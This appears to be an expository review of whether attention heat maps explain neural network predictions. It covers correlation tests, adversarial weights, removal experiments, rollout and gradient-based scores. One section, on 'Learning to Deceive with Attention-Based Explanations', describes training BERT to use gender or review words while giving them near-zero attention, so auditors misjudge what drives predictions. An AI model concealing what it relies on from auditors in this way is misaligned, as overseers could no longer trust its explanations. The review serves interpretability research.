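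Examining one weight matrix is also not enough to determine what a transformer computes. Wen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large random transformer can closely approximate many different smaller ones if some of its weights are set to zero. Two of the resulting models can have the same weights in any chosen matrix and still compute different functions.

### Comparing several seeds

A missing pattern in an attention map is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to learn the structure in its data. The topic model, for example, could store its groups in the embeddings instead. A pattern may also appear in one trained model but not in another with the same architecture and data. For this reason, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against drawing general conclusions from individual heads, and compares heads across models trained from different seeds.

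Wen and colleagues accept that readable patterns can emerge, though their results suggest that such patterns may be infrequent. They argue that larger models have at least as many solutions, since extra layers can pass their input on unchanged. But this argument doesn't show which solutions training finds. Nichani and colleagues studied links between tokens and found that training did lead to a readable map. In their task, each token needed its parent's symbol, which an average over other tokens could not reliably replace.

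Models trained from different seeds can also learn the same attention pattern in different heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for heads in small language models that attend to the previous token. Across seeds of the same model, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied considerably. Comparing same-numbered heads in two models could therefore miss a pattern that both have learned.

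## The dispute over attention as an explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) also centers on the possibility of reaching the same output with different attention weights. At the time, researchers often highlighted the words with the highest weights and presented them as the reasons for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this practice and concluded that it was usually unjustified. Other researchers replied within months, and the dispute continues. Researchers disagree about both how models behave and what counts as an explanation.

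### Correlations, shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace argue that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

Most of the experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time in both directions. For each word, it produces a vector called a hidden state, which can carry information from the whole text. A single attention layer then compares every hidden state with one query, so the heat map has only one row. The model makes its prediction from the average of the hidden states, weighted by attention. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also used an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately before the attention layer.

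The models classified film reviews, tweets, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also answered questions about short texts and predicted whether one sentence follows from another.

To test the first property, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other measures. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out method deletes a word and records how much the output changes. They compared how the measures ranked the words using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, two rankings agree on 70% of pairs when τ is 0.4 and on 55% when τ is 0.1.

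The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure. Where there is a range, it covers the two classes.

| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Short film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
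| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Many words in a long text barely matter, and ranking them almost at random could lower τ. But the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was usually much higher than either measure's correlation with attention. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might still agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

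To test the second property, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and left the hidden states unchanged. The typical change in output was often small, even when one word had received most of the attention. The main exception was texts that the model classified as showing diabetes, where shuffling often changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those texts are strong evidence of the diagnosis.

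They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that give weight to entirely different words. For many texts, they found adversarial weights with a divergence close to this maximum.

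#### The film-review example

The writer of one negative review considers leaving after 15 minutes and calls the film a "waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heat map highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the probability at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights typically changed the probability by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either word is misleading.

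A BiLSTM spreads information across hidden states, which could explain this result. Suppose the model converts a number into a probability, with −4.6 giving 0.01 and 0 giving 0.5. If every hidden state encodes the negative sentiment and contributes −4.6, any attention weights produce an average of −4.6 and a probability of 0.01. If only the state for "waste" contributes −4.6 and the others contribute 0, moving all attention from "waste" to "was" raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The second case is more likely when the encoder processes words separately, which fits the higher correlations for the averaging encoder.

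Tutek and Šnajder (2020) similarly argue in *Staying True to Your Word* that a hidden state does not have to preserve the word at its position, because training a classifier rewards correct labels. They tried to strengthen the link between each word and its hidden state by adding the word's embedding to the hidden state, penalising the distance between the two, or training the model to fill in masked words as well as classify. They argue that such changes can make attention a more faithful guide to a recurrent model's decisions.

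### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a lower standard. They asked only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer, whatever words those states represent. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

Their models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings. Some had a final attention layer over sentences, and others had one over all the words. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of cases, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence had even less effect. In only about 1% to 3% of cases, removing the random sentence changed the decision and removing the most attended one did not.

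Removing the most important sentence may not change a decision if other sentences also support it. A question may mention sport several times, for example. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one by one until the decision changed, and compared different orders of removal. If another order needs fewer removals than ranking by attention weight, the items with the highest weights are not the smallest set that supports the decision.

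Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" when a weighted average is above zero. Three sentences have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and contribute values of 1, 4 and −3, so the average is 1.1. Removing the most attended sentence leaves rescaled weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and an average of 1.2, so the decision stays the same. Removing only the second sentence gives an average of about −0.14 and reverses the decision. Removing sentences in order of attention therefore takes two removals to reverse the decision, while starting with the second sentence takes one.

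Serrano and Smith compared attention with an order based on gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each weight would affect the decision. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention to change the decision for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Gradients have an advantage in this test because they estimate the effect of changing the weights, which is close to what the test measures. Even so, the attention weights often failed to rank the most influential items first.

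The results depended heavily on the type of encoder. With recurrent encoders, which let information travel across the whole text, decisions often changed only after many items were removed. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Attention was therefore more informative when each vector still represented mainly its own word.

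### The case against swapping weights

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but reject the conclusions from shuffled and adversarial weights. They first object that training adjusts the attention layer together with the other layers, so replacing the attention weights by hand produces a combination that the model may never compute. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text, without finding a single set of trained parameters that produces them all.

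The second objection is that one explanation doesn't exclude others. The film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens, and the model reduces each review's hidden states to one prediction. Many sets of attention weights can give the same prediction, but the model computes only one of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore describe attention as *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation.

Jain and Wallace had anticipated both points. They acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction might have several valid explanations. In their view, a model should then highlight all of them. Their experiment shows that the original weights weren't necessary for the output, given the hidden states, but not that the trained model could have used the alternatives.

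#### Uniform weights and different seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first compares a BiLSTM that learns its attention weights with one trained with uniform weights. They measured performance by the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is at most 1. Uniform attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDb film reviews. The drop was less than 0.01 on SST, AG News and 20 Newsgroups.

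"Attention is not not Explanation" concluded that the two news datasets were unsuitable for testing whether learned attention explains a model's predictions, because models didn't need it on those datasets. 20 Newsgroups had also produced some of the lowest correlations in the original study, "Attention is not Explanation". Excluding that dataset removes an extreme result, but the correlations on the film reviews and medical texts were modest too.

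In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight BiLSTMs from different random seeds to measure how much attention varies between ordinary models. The weights were fairly stable on SST but varied considerably for texts labeled negative for diabetes. Very different adversarial weights are less surprising for those texts, since ordinary training also produces different weights.

#### An adversary trained on the whole dataset

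For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention. For each text it minimises

loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The subscripts a and b mark the adversary and the original model, ŷ is a model's predicted probabilities, and α is its attention weights. TVD is the total variation distance, which for two classes equals the change in probability. KL measures how much the two models' attention weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference.

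The objection about detached weights does not apply to this approach, because the adversary computes its own weights. On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries with F1 scores close to those of the original models. The adversaries' predictions differed from the originals' by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average, while the average divergence between their attention weights was 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of about 0.69. With a larger λ, the film-review adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 and still had an F1 score of 0.905.

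These results partly support Jain and Wallace, since trained models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. But the separate searches made this look easier than it is, because for the same change in prediction they usually found more extreme weights than a single adversary could produce for the whole dataset.

Tutek and Šnajder object that the test requires the adversary to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, which may lead it to use the same patterns in the data and therefore similar attention. A different training objective might allow larger differences in attention.

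#### Useful weights are not necessarily faithful

The fourth test gives the attention weights to a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network that processes each word separately and combines the results with fixed weights. If the attention weights identify informative words, they should help this network even though it can't use context. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
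|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original BiLSTM's weights worked better than uniform weights or the weights the network learned itself. The adversary's weights worked much worse, except on anaemia, where they were also closer to the original weights. The original weights therefore weren't arbitrary, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that they capture something meaningful about the relationship between words and labels.

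This is stronger evidence that attention reflects structure in the data than that it explains a particular prediction. The simpler network's results show that the highlighted words are informative, but they do not establish that the BiLSTM relied on them. Conversely, suppose an adversary moves the information about "waste" into the hidden state for "was" and attends to that state. Its attention weights correctly show where it reads the information, but they are a poor guide for a network that processes "was" without the surrounding words.

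### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give almost no attention to chosen words while still using them. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention on the chosen words. The penalty is about 0.69λ when they receive half the attention and 0.01λ when they receive 1%. For models with several heads, Pruthi and colleagues penalised either the average attention to these words or the highest attention in any head. The second version is meant for cases where an auditor checks each head separately.

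The first task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and most of the male non-surgeons from the data, so that words such as "he" and "Ms." helped predict the occupation. In the second task, pronouns determined the correct label. The third task added an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film-review sentence, and the penalty applied to the review sentence. In the fourth, the model predicted admission to graduate school from reference letters, and the penalty applied to the student's rank and percentile.

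The table shows results, in percentages, for BERT with the penalty on the highest attention in any head, at λ = 0.1. "Without the words" is the accuracy when the researchers deleted or anonymised those words.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Normal accuracy | Normal attention | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.1 | below 0.001 |
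| Gender | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.9 | below 0.001 |
| Film reviews | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.7 | below 0.01 |
| Reference letters | 68.2 | 74.7 | 28.9 | 76.7 | 0.6 |

The film reviews are the clearest case because BERT could only guess without the review. Its 90.7% accuracy therefore shows that it still used the review, even though its attention weights suggested otherwise. The method was less successful with simpler models, which lost much of their accuracy on this task when they reduced attention to the review.

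Pruthi and colleagues traced two ways in which the simpler models used the words while giving them little attention. In the gender task, a BiLSTM still classified over 99% of texts correctly after the researchers set its remaining attention to the pronouns to zero, because its recurrent connections had already passed the information to neighbouring hidden states. A model without an encoder fell to about 50% in the same test, so it must have used the pronouns directly. Its vectors for the pronouns were much longer, which offset their low attention weights. For example, a word with 0.8% of the attention and a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a word with 80% and a vector of ordinary length.

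The experiment shows that low attention to gender words can't prove a model makes no use of gender, especially when the model's developer has a reason to conceal that use. Ordinary training doesn't include the experiment's penalty, so the result doesn't show that attention is misleading in ordinary models.

### Faithfulness and human judgement

Pruthi and colleagues also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students who didn't know about the research. All the predictions came from BiLSTMs that used gender and were about 96% accurate. For each of three kinds of attention, the students saw 50 examples and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They then rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions.

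| Attention | Predictions judged to depend on gender | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 3.00 |
| Adversarial, using the method of Wiegreffe and Pinter | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trained to avoid gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

The students didn't trust the adversarial attention, which often highlighted one uninformative word. The attention trained to avoid gender words still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", so it seemed almost as trustworthy as the original. Three people are too few to estimate how often such maps would mislead others, but the results show how a plausible explanation can be unfaithful.

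Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already knew how the model reached its decision, they wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the words people marked as important, because a faithful explanation of a wrong or biased prediction should show the bad reasons behind it, even if a person would consider them irrelevant.

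Some later work still mixes the two standards. Tutek and Šnajder, for example, define attention weights as faithful when most of the weight falls on words a human reader considers relevant to the task. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this measures plausibility. If a model predicts an occupation from "Ms.", a faithful map should highlight that word whether or not a reader thinks it ought to matter.

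#### Do heat maps help people predict a model's mistakes?

A human study can still test whether explanations are useful. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, recruited 180 people without a background in computer vision, deep learning or language processing, and divided them into nine groups. Everyone saw images of birds and a neural network's predictions. Eight groups also saw one of eight kinds of explanation. The participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly.

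Five groups who saw heat maps did not make significantly better judgements than people without explanations. Two other methods led to significantly better judgements. One identified concepts that influenced the classification, and the other showed how an image would have to change to receive a different label. Participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9, and that of the three alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

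Despite its title, this study used maps from five methods other than transformer attention weights, such as Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight regions of an image. The model was VGG-16, a convolutional network. The study also assumed, without testing, that the maps were faithful. It is therefore evidence that highlighting parts of an input may not help people anticipate a model's errors, which could also be a problem for attention maps.

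### What the two sides disagree about

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the papers that followed the first exchange. Many of the apparent contradictions between those papers come from different definitions of an explanation, or from experiments on different tasks and models.

#### Disagreements of definition

One disagreement is whether an explanation has to be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some definitions require only a plausible account of a decision. By that standard, a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong, and people have to judge whether an explanation is convincing. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that uniqueness matters if attention is supposed to show which inputs were responsible for a prediction. In that case, if very different attention weights give the same prediction, that is evidence against using attention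 as an explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to two assumptions about reasoning. Jain and Wallace assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if it reasons in similar ways, so it is a problem for treating attention as an explanation if two different maps for the same text produce nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so they look for a second trained model that makes the same predictions with different attention.

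Both assumptions can fail. Two programs can sort a list with different algorithms and always return the same result, so accurate descriptions of how they work should differ. Likewise, two trained models with different attention maps may use different procedures, so the difference alone doesn't prove that either map is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies a model, so researchers can almost always find an input on which the explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input. An attention map could then be good enough for one purpose without being a reliable explanation in general.

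Bibal and colleagues report that Grimsley and colleagues argued in 2020 that attention weights alone can't provide a causal explanation, because their effect on the output can't be isolated from the rest of the model. This resembles the objection to swapping weights by hand. An experiment can measure the effect of a swap, but researchers still have to decide whether that effect describes the original model's reasoning.

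#### Disagreements of fact

Experiments can show whether attention agrees with another measure, but not whether that measure is right. Both sides in 2019 accepted the correlation test. Bibal and colleagues describe later experiments in which Neely and colleagues found little agreement among several established explanation methods, including attention, and concluded that agreement shouldn't be used to test explanations. Low correlations with gradients are therefore a warning about attention, but they don't prove that gradients give the correct ranking.

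The task also affects the results. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) compared tasks that have one input text with tasks that have two. In a sample of single-text cases, most predictions stayed correct after the researchers shuffled the attention weights. Shuffling had a greater effect in tasks with two texts, and the paper concludes that attention does reflect the model's reasoning in those tasks.

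One reason is where the query comes from. A single-text classifier can use the same learned query for every input, so attention acts much like a gate that scales each hidden state. In question answering, the query depends on the question, so the same sentence can receive high attention for one question and low attention for another.

Alternative attention maps can still be misleading in question answering. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces an example in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden and the question is "Where is Sandra?" The original attention highlights "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. Adversarial attention highlights the same word in the sentence about John, and the output barely changes. Both maps highlight the right answer, but only the first suggests that the model used the right sentence.

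*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that theory hasn't settled the dispute. Some researchers still treat attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, defends the use of attention to explain which sentences of a legal case matter, and tests it by removing the sentences that receive the most attention. This can show that those sentences matter to the prediction. To show that attention ranks sentences well, the researchers would also have to compare other removals, as Serrano and Smith did.

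### From recurrent networks to transformers

The main 2019 experiments used one attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and its attention layers mix information between tokens. The correlations and removal counts from recurrent models therefore can't be used as estimates for transformers.

Mixed hidden states are also a problem in transformers. Brunner and colleagues found extensive mixing in BERT, so a high weight on "was" in a late layer may reflect information from "waste", just as it could in the BiLSTM.

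A transformer's residual connections could limit this problem, much like one of Tutek and Šnajder's changes to recurrent models. But later layers can still add so much information from other words that the original word contributes little.

The finding that shuffled weights often leave predictions unchanged is less likely to hold for self-attention networks. Bibal and colleagues report that, in the comparison across tasks, changing these networks' weights considerably reduced their performance. This shows that the networks need their learned attention patterns, but not that the highest weight in a row marks the most important token. On long inputs, a head can still produce the same output with different weights.

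The evidence from deliberately trained models applies more directly, because Pruthi and colleagues manipulated BERT itself. However, they restricted its attention so that the chosen words and the other words couldn't exchange information. Wen and colleagues later found that small transformers trained in the ordinary way on bracket strings could perform equally well with very different attention maps.

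Studies of the transformers BERT and GPT-2 have also found heads that follow grammar, for example by attending to the objects of verbs or to certain parts of speech. Bibal and colleagues, who cite this work, consider such patterns a possible global explanation, meaning an account of a model's general behaviour. The 2019 dispute was mainly about local explanations of individual predictions. A head can follow grammar throughout a large collection of texts and still have no effect on a particular answer. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) similarly notes that attention maps can show linguistically plausible patterns even when the underlying computation isn't about relations between words.

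The early studies also mostly examined classifiers, where a changed label is a clear sign that a removal mattered. Serrano and Smith warned that this sign is too crude for a language model, which has thousands of possible next tokens and might produce a different one after almost any intervention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) therefore redirects language models' attention and checks whether their behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

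## What must be added to a heat map to explain an output

A bright cell in an attention heat map means one token's value vector gets a large weight in another token's update. To explain an output, an analyst also needs to know how long that vector is, what later layers do with it, and whether it raises or lowers the probability of the answer. Researchers have developed methods for finding each of these, but most only describe the computation, so researchers also change the attention and measure the effect.

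### How much each token adds

If a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, the heat map shows the first with nine times the weight of the second. But if the first token's value vector has length 0.01 and the second's has length 1, the first adds a vector of length 0.009 to the head's output, and the second adds one of length 0.1, which is about eleven times as long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length, or norm, of the weighted vector:

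‖A_ij f(x_j)‖, where f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x_j is token j's vector as it enters the layer. W_V and b_V turn it into a value vector, and the output matrix W_O converts that into the vector the head can add to the residual stream.

They applied this norm-based measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. For the separator token, the attention weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to come with short vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The separator therefore contributed much less than its weights suggested, as with other sinks that have short value vectors. Effective attention can fail to show this on short inputs, while the norm-based measure works at any length.

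Rarer words also had longer vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, but the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was 0.06. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words in a way that its heat maps barely show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on a German-to-English translation model, checking it against reference alignments that match words in the two languages. Choosing the German word with the highest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer. Choosing the word with the largest norm lowered it to 25.0%, which was better than one standard alignment program (28.4%) but worse than another (21.0%).

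The best layer also had the largest average norm, so an analyst could have found it without the reference alignments. But this worked only for alignments between German words and the English word entering the decoder. For alignments with the word the decoder was about to produce, the layer with the largest average norm had an error rate of 83.0%.

A norm also ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other both get high scores. In the four-token example with "frog" and "algebra", setting every value to 1 gives a norm-based map with the same two squares as the attention map, although the output doesn't distinguish the topics.

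### Where a head attends and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues divide a head into two circuits. The query–key circuit determines where it attends, and the output–value circuit determines what it writes to the residual stream when it attends to a token. For a one-layer model without feed-forward networks, they write each circuit as a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary:

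query–key table = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

output–value table = W_U W_OV W_E

W_E holds the token embeddings, W_QK combines the query and key matrices, and W_OV combines the value and output matrices. W_U turns the final vector into a logit, the score before the last softmax, for each possible next token. Each entry in the output–value table therefore shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. The attention heat map depends only on the query–key table.

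In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy, meaning that attending to a token tended to raise that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues inferred this from the eigenvalues of the output–value table, which they consider strong but not conclusive evidence.

Separating the circuits also explains some of the model's errors. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay". The head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", but its output depends only on "keep", so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

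To isolate what the heads write, an analyst can record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second run. In a model without feed-forward networks, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, so the analyst can add up the tokens' contributions exactly. This explains how the attended tokens affected the output, but not why the heads attended to them.

With more layers, an earlier head can change a later head's queries and keys, and therefore where that head attends, or it can change the value vectors that the later head moves. In the second case, the two heads act like a single head that moves information in two steps.

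### Following information through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which combines the maps of successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to a later vector. It averages the attention matrices of a layer's heads and then averages the result with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection:

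Â = ½A + ½I

The rollout is the product of these matrices over all L layers:

R = Â_L … Â_2 Â_1

Suppose a classifier reads the final vector of a special start token. In layer 1, "was" gives 0.8 of its attention to "waste" and 0.2 to itself, while every other token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the start token attends only to "was". Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix changes the layer 1 row for "was" to 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on "waste", and the layer 2 row for the start token to 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on "was".

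Multiplying the weights along each path assigns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the start token's final row to "waste", 0.3 to "was" and 0.5 to the start token itself. The heat map of layer 2 alone shows zero weight on "waste".

A second method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the largest amount that can flow between two tokens. The narrowest pipe on the path from the start token to "waste" has a capacity of 0.4, so the flow along that path is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

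Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between this change and the attention scores for the token that the classifier reads.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
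|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow were much better than attention weights in later layers, where each vector already mixes information from many words. But they helped little with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after fine-tuning on film-review sentences. In its last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

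#### What rollout leaves out

Rollout leaves out the value vectors, the output matrices and the feed-forward networks. It also assigns the residual connection a fixed weight of one half, regardless of the vectors' lengths.

Multiplying many layers together can also erase the blocks in a heat map. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 measurements, mostly from blood tests. They compared the rows of the rollout matrix using the Dobrushin coefficient, which is 0 if all the rows are identical and 1 if at least two rows have no overlap. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy barely changed.

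A map whose rows are all the same can show vertical stripes but not the squares that mark clusters. If every layer had the attention weights of the four-token example, rollout over 20 layers would give a weight of about 0.27 to a word from the same topic and 0.23 to a word from the other topic. The topics would almost disappear from the rollout map, even though each layer's own map showed them clearly.

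The shared row may still contain information about which tokens matter. Biccari and colleagues found that it was nearly uniform in untrained models and clearly uneven in trained ones. Its six highest-ranked measurements overlapped on average by 50% to 78% with those from a gradient-based method, but the correlation between the full rankings was close to zero. The researchers treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as a causal explanation.

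A causal mask also biases rollout towards early tokens, so Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the mask. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text from images, large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches, possibly because of the mask.

Generated text adds further steps, since an answer can depend on the prompt through sentences the model wrote earlier. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, extend the idea behind rollout to these steps. They estimate how much each generated token depends on every earlier token, scale these influences to sum to one, and add up all the paths from the prompt to the answer. If A is the matrix of direct influences, the total is

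A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this improved the scores of existing methods by up to 40% on average. But Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero, because positive and negative effects could cancel or make the totals unstable. Their graph therefore can't show that part of a prompt made an answer less likely.

### Whether a token supports or opposes the output

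Attention weights, norms and rollout are never negative, so they can't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Rollout also gives the same map whichever answer the analyst wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out.

One solution is to multiply each attention weight by its gradient, the measure that Serrano and Smith compared with attention:

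importance of token i = α_i × ∂y/∂α_i

Here α_i is the attention weight and y is the score of the predicted class. In the earlier example from the removal tests, three sentences had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 1, 4 and −3. The output is the weighted sum of the values, so the gradient for each weight is that sentence's value, and the products of weight and gradient are 0.5, 1.2 and −0.6. The second sentence now ranks first, which fits the finding that removing it alone reverses the decision. The third sentence's negative product means that it opposes the decision.

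In that example, the products add up exactly to the output of 1.1. In a deep network, the gradient is reliable only for small changes, so the product may not predict how the output changes when the analyst removes a token.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, compared the two rankings by deleting the top-ranked word from each text. They averaged the results over five datasets and five encoders, including BERT. With the dot-product attention that transformers use, deleting the word with the highest attention weight changed 5.4% of decisions, while deleting the word with the highest product changed 8.2%. With an older form of attention, the figures were 8.4% and 11.7%. The product is better at finding influential words, but most decisions stayed the same when the top-ranked word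 was deleted, whichever ranking was used.

#### The faithfulness violation test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether explanations correctly show if a token supports or opposes the model's answer. They removed the token with the largest absolute score and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. If the score was positive but the model became more confident, the token had opposed the answer and the explanation counted as a violation.

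They applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets. The table shows the share of violations for versions of attention on reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
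| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Norm-based scores did about as badly as raw attention because they too are always positive. However, multiplying attention by only the size of the gradient also reduced violations, even though those scores are never negative either. So part of the improvement must come from choosing a different top token.

Liu and colleagues found more violations in networks with more layers, and attention × gradient did worse in transformers than in simpler models. The test covers only one token per input. A model may also respond oddly to an input with a missing token, so Liu and colleagues averaged the results of three ways of removing tokens to reduce this risk.

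### Changing attention in language models

A more direct way to test a heat map is to intervene by changing the attention pattern it shows. If the pattern matters to the output, the output should change in a predictable way.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help carry context forward. The experiment added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer. If the tokens carry context by receiving attention, giving them more should improve the model's use of distant context.

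With the largest constant, 2, average attention to these tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, a relative increase of 16%, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a relative increase of 24%.

| Model | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better at short distances and worse at long ones, with almost no net effect |

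The paper concludes that average attention mostly describes the computation and doesn't determine the result, but the evidence for this is limited. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, while the most important null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also report effects as changes in "degradation", which the paper defines only as the decline of attention with distance, so it's unclear how directly the figures measure predictions.

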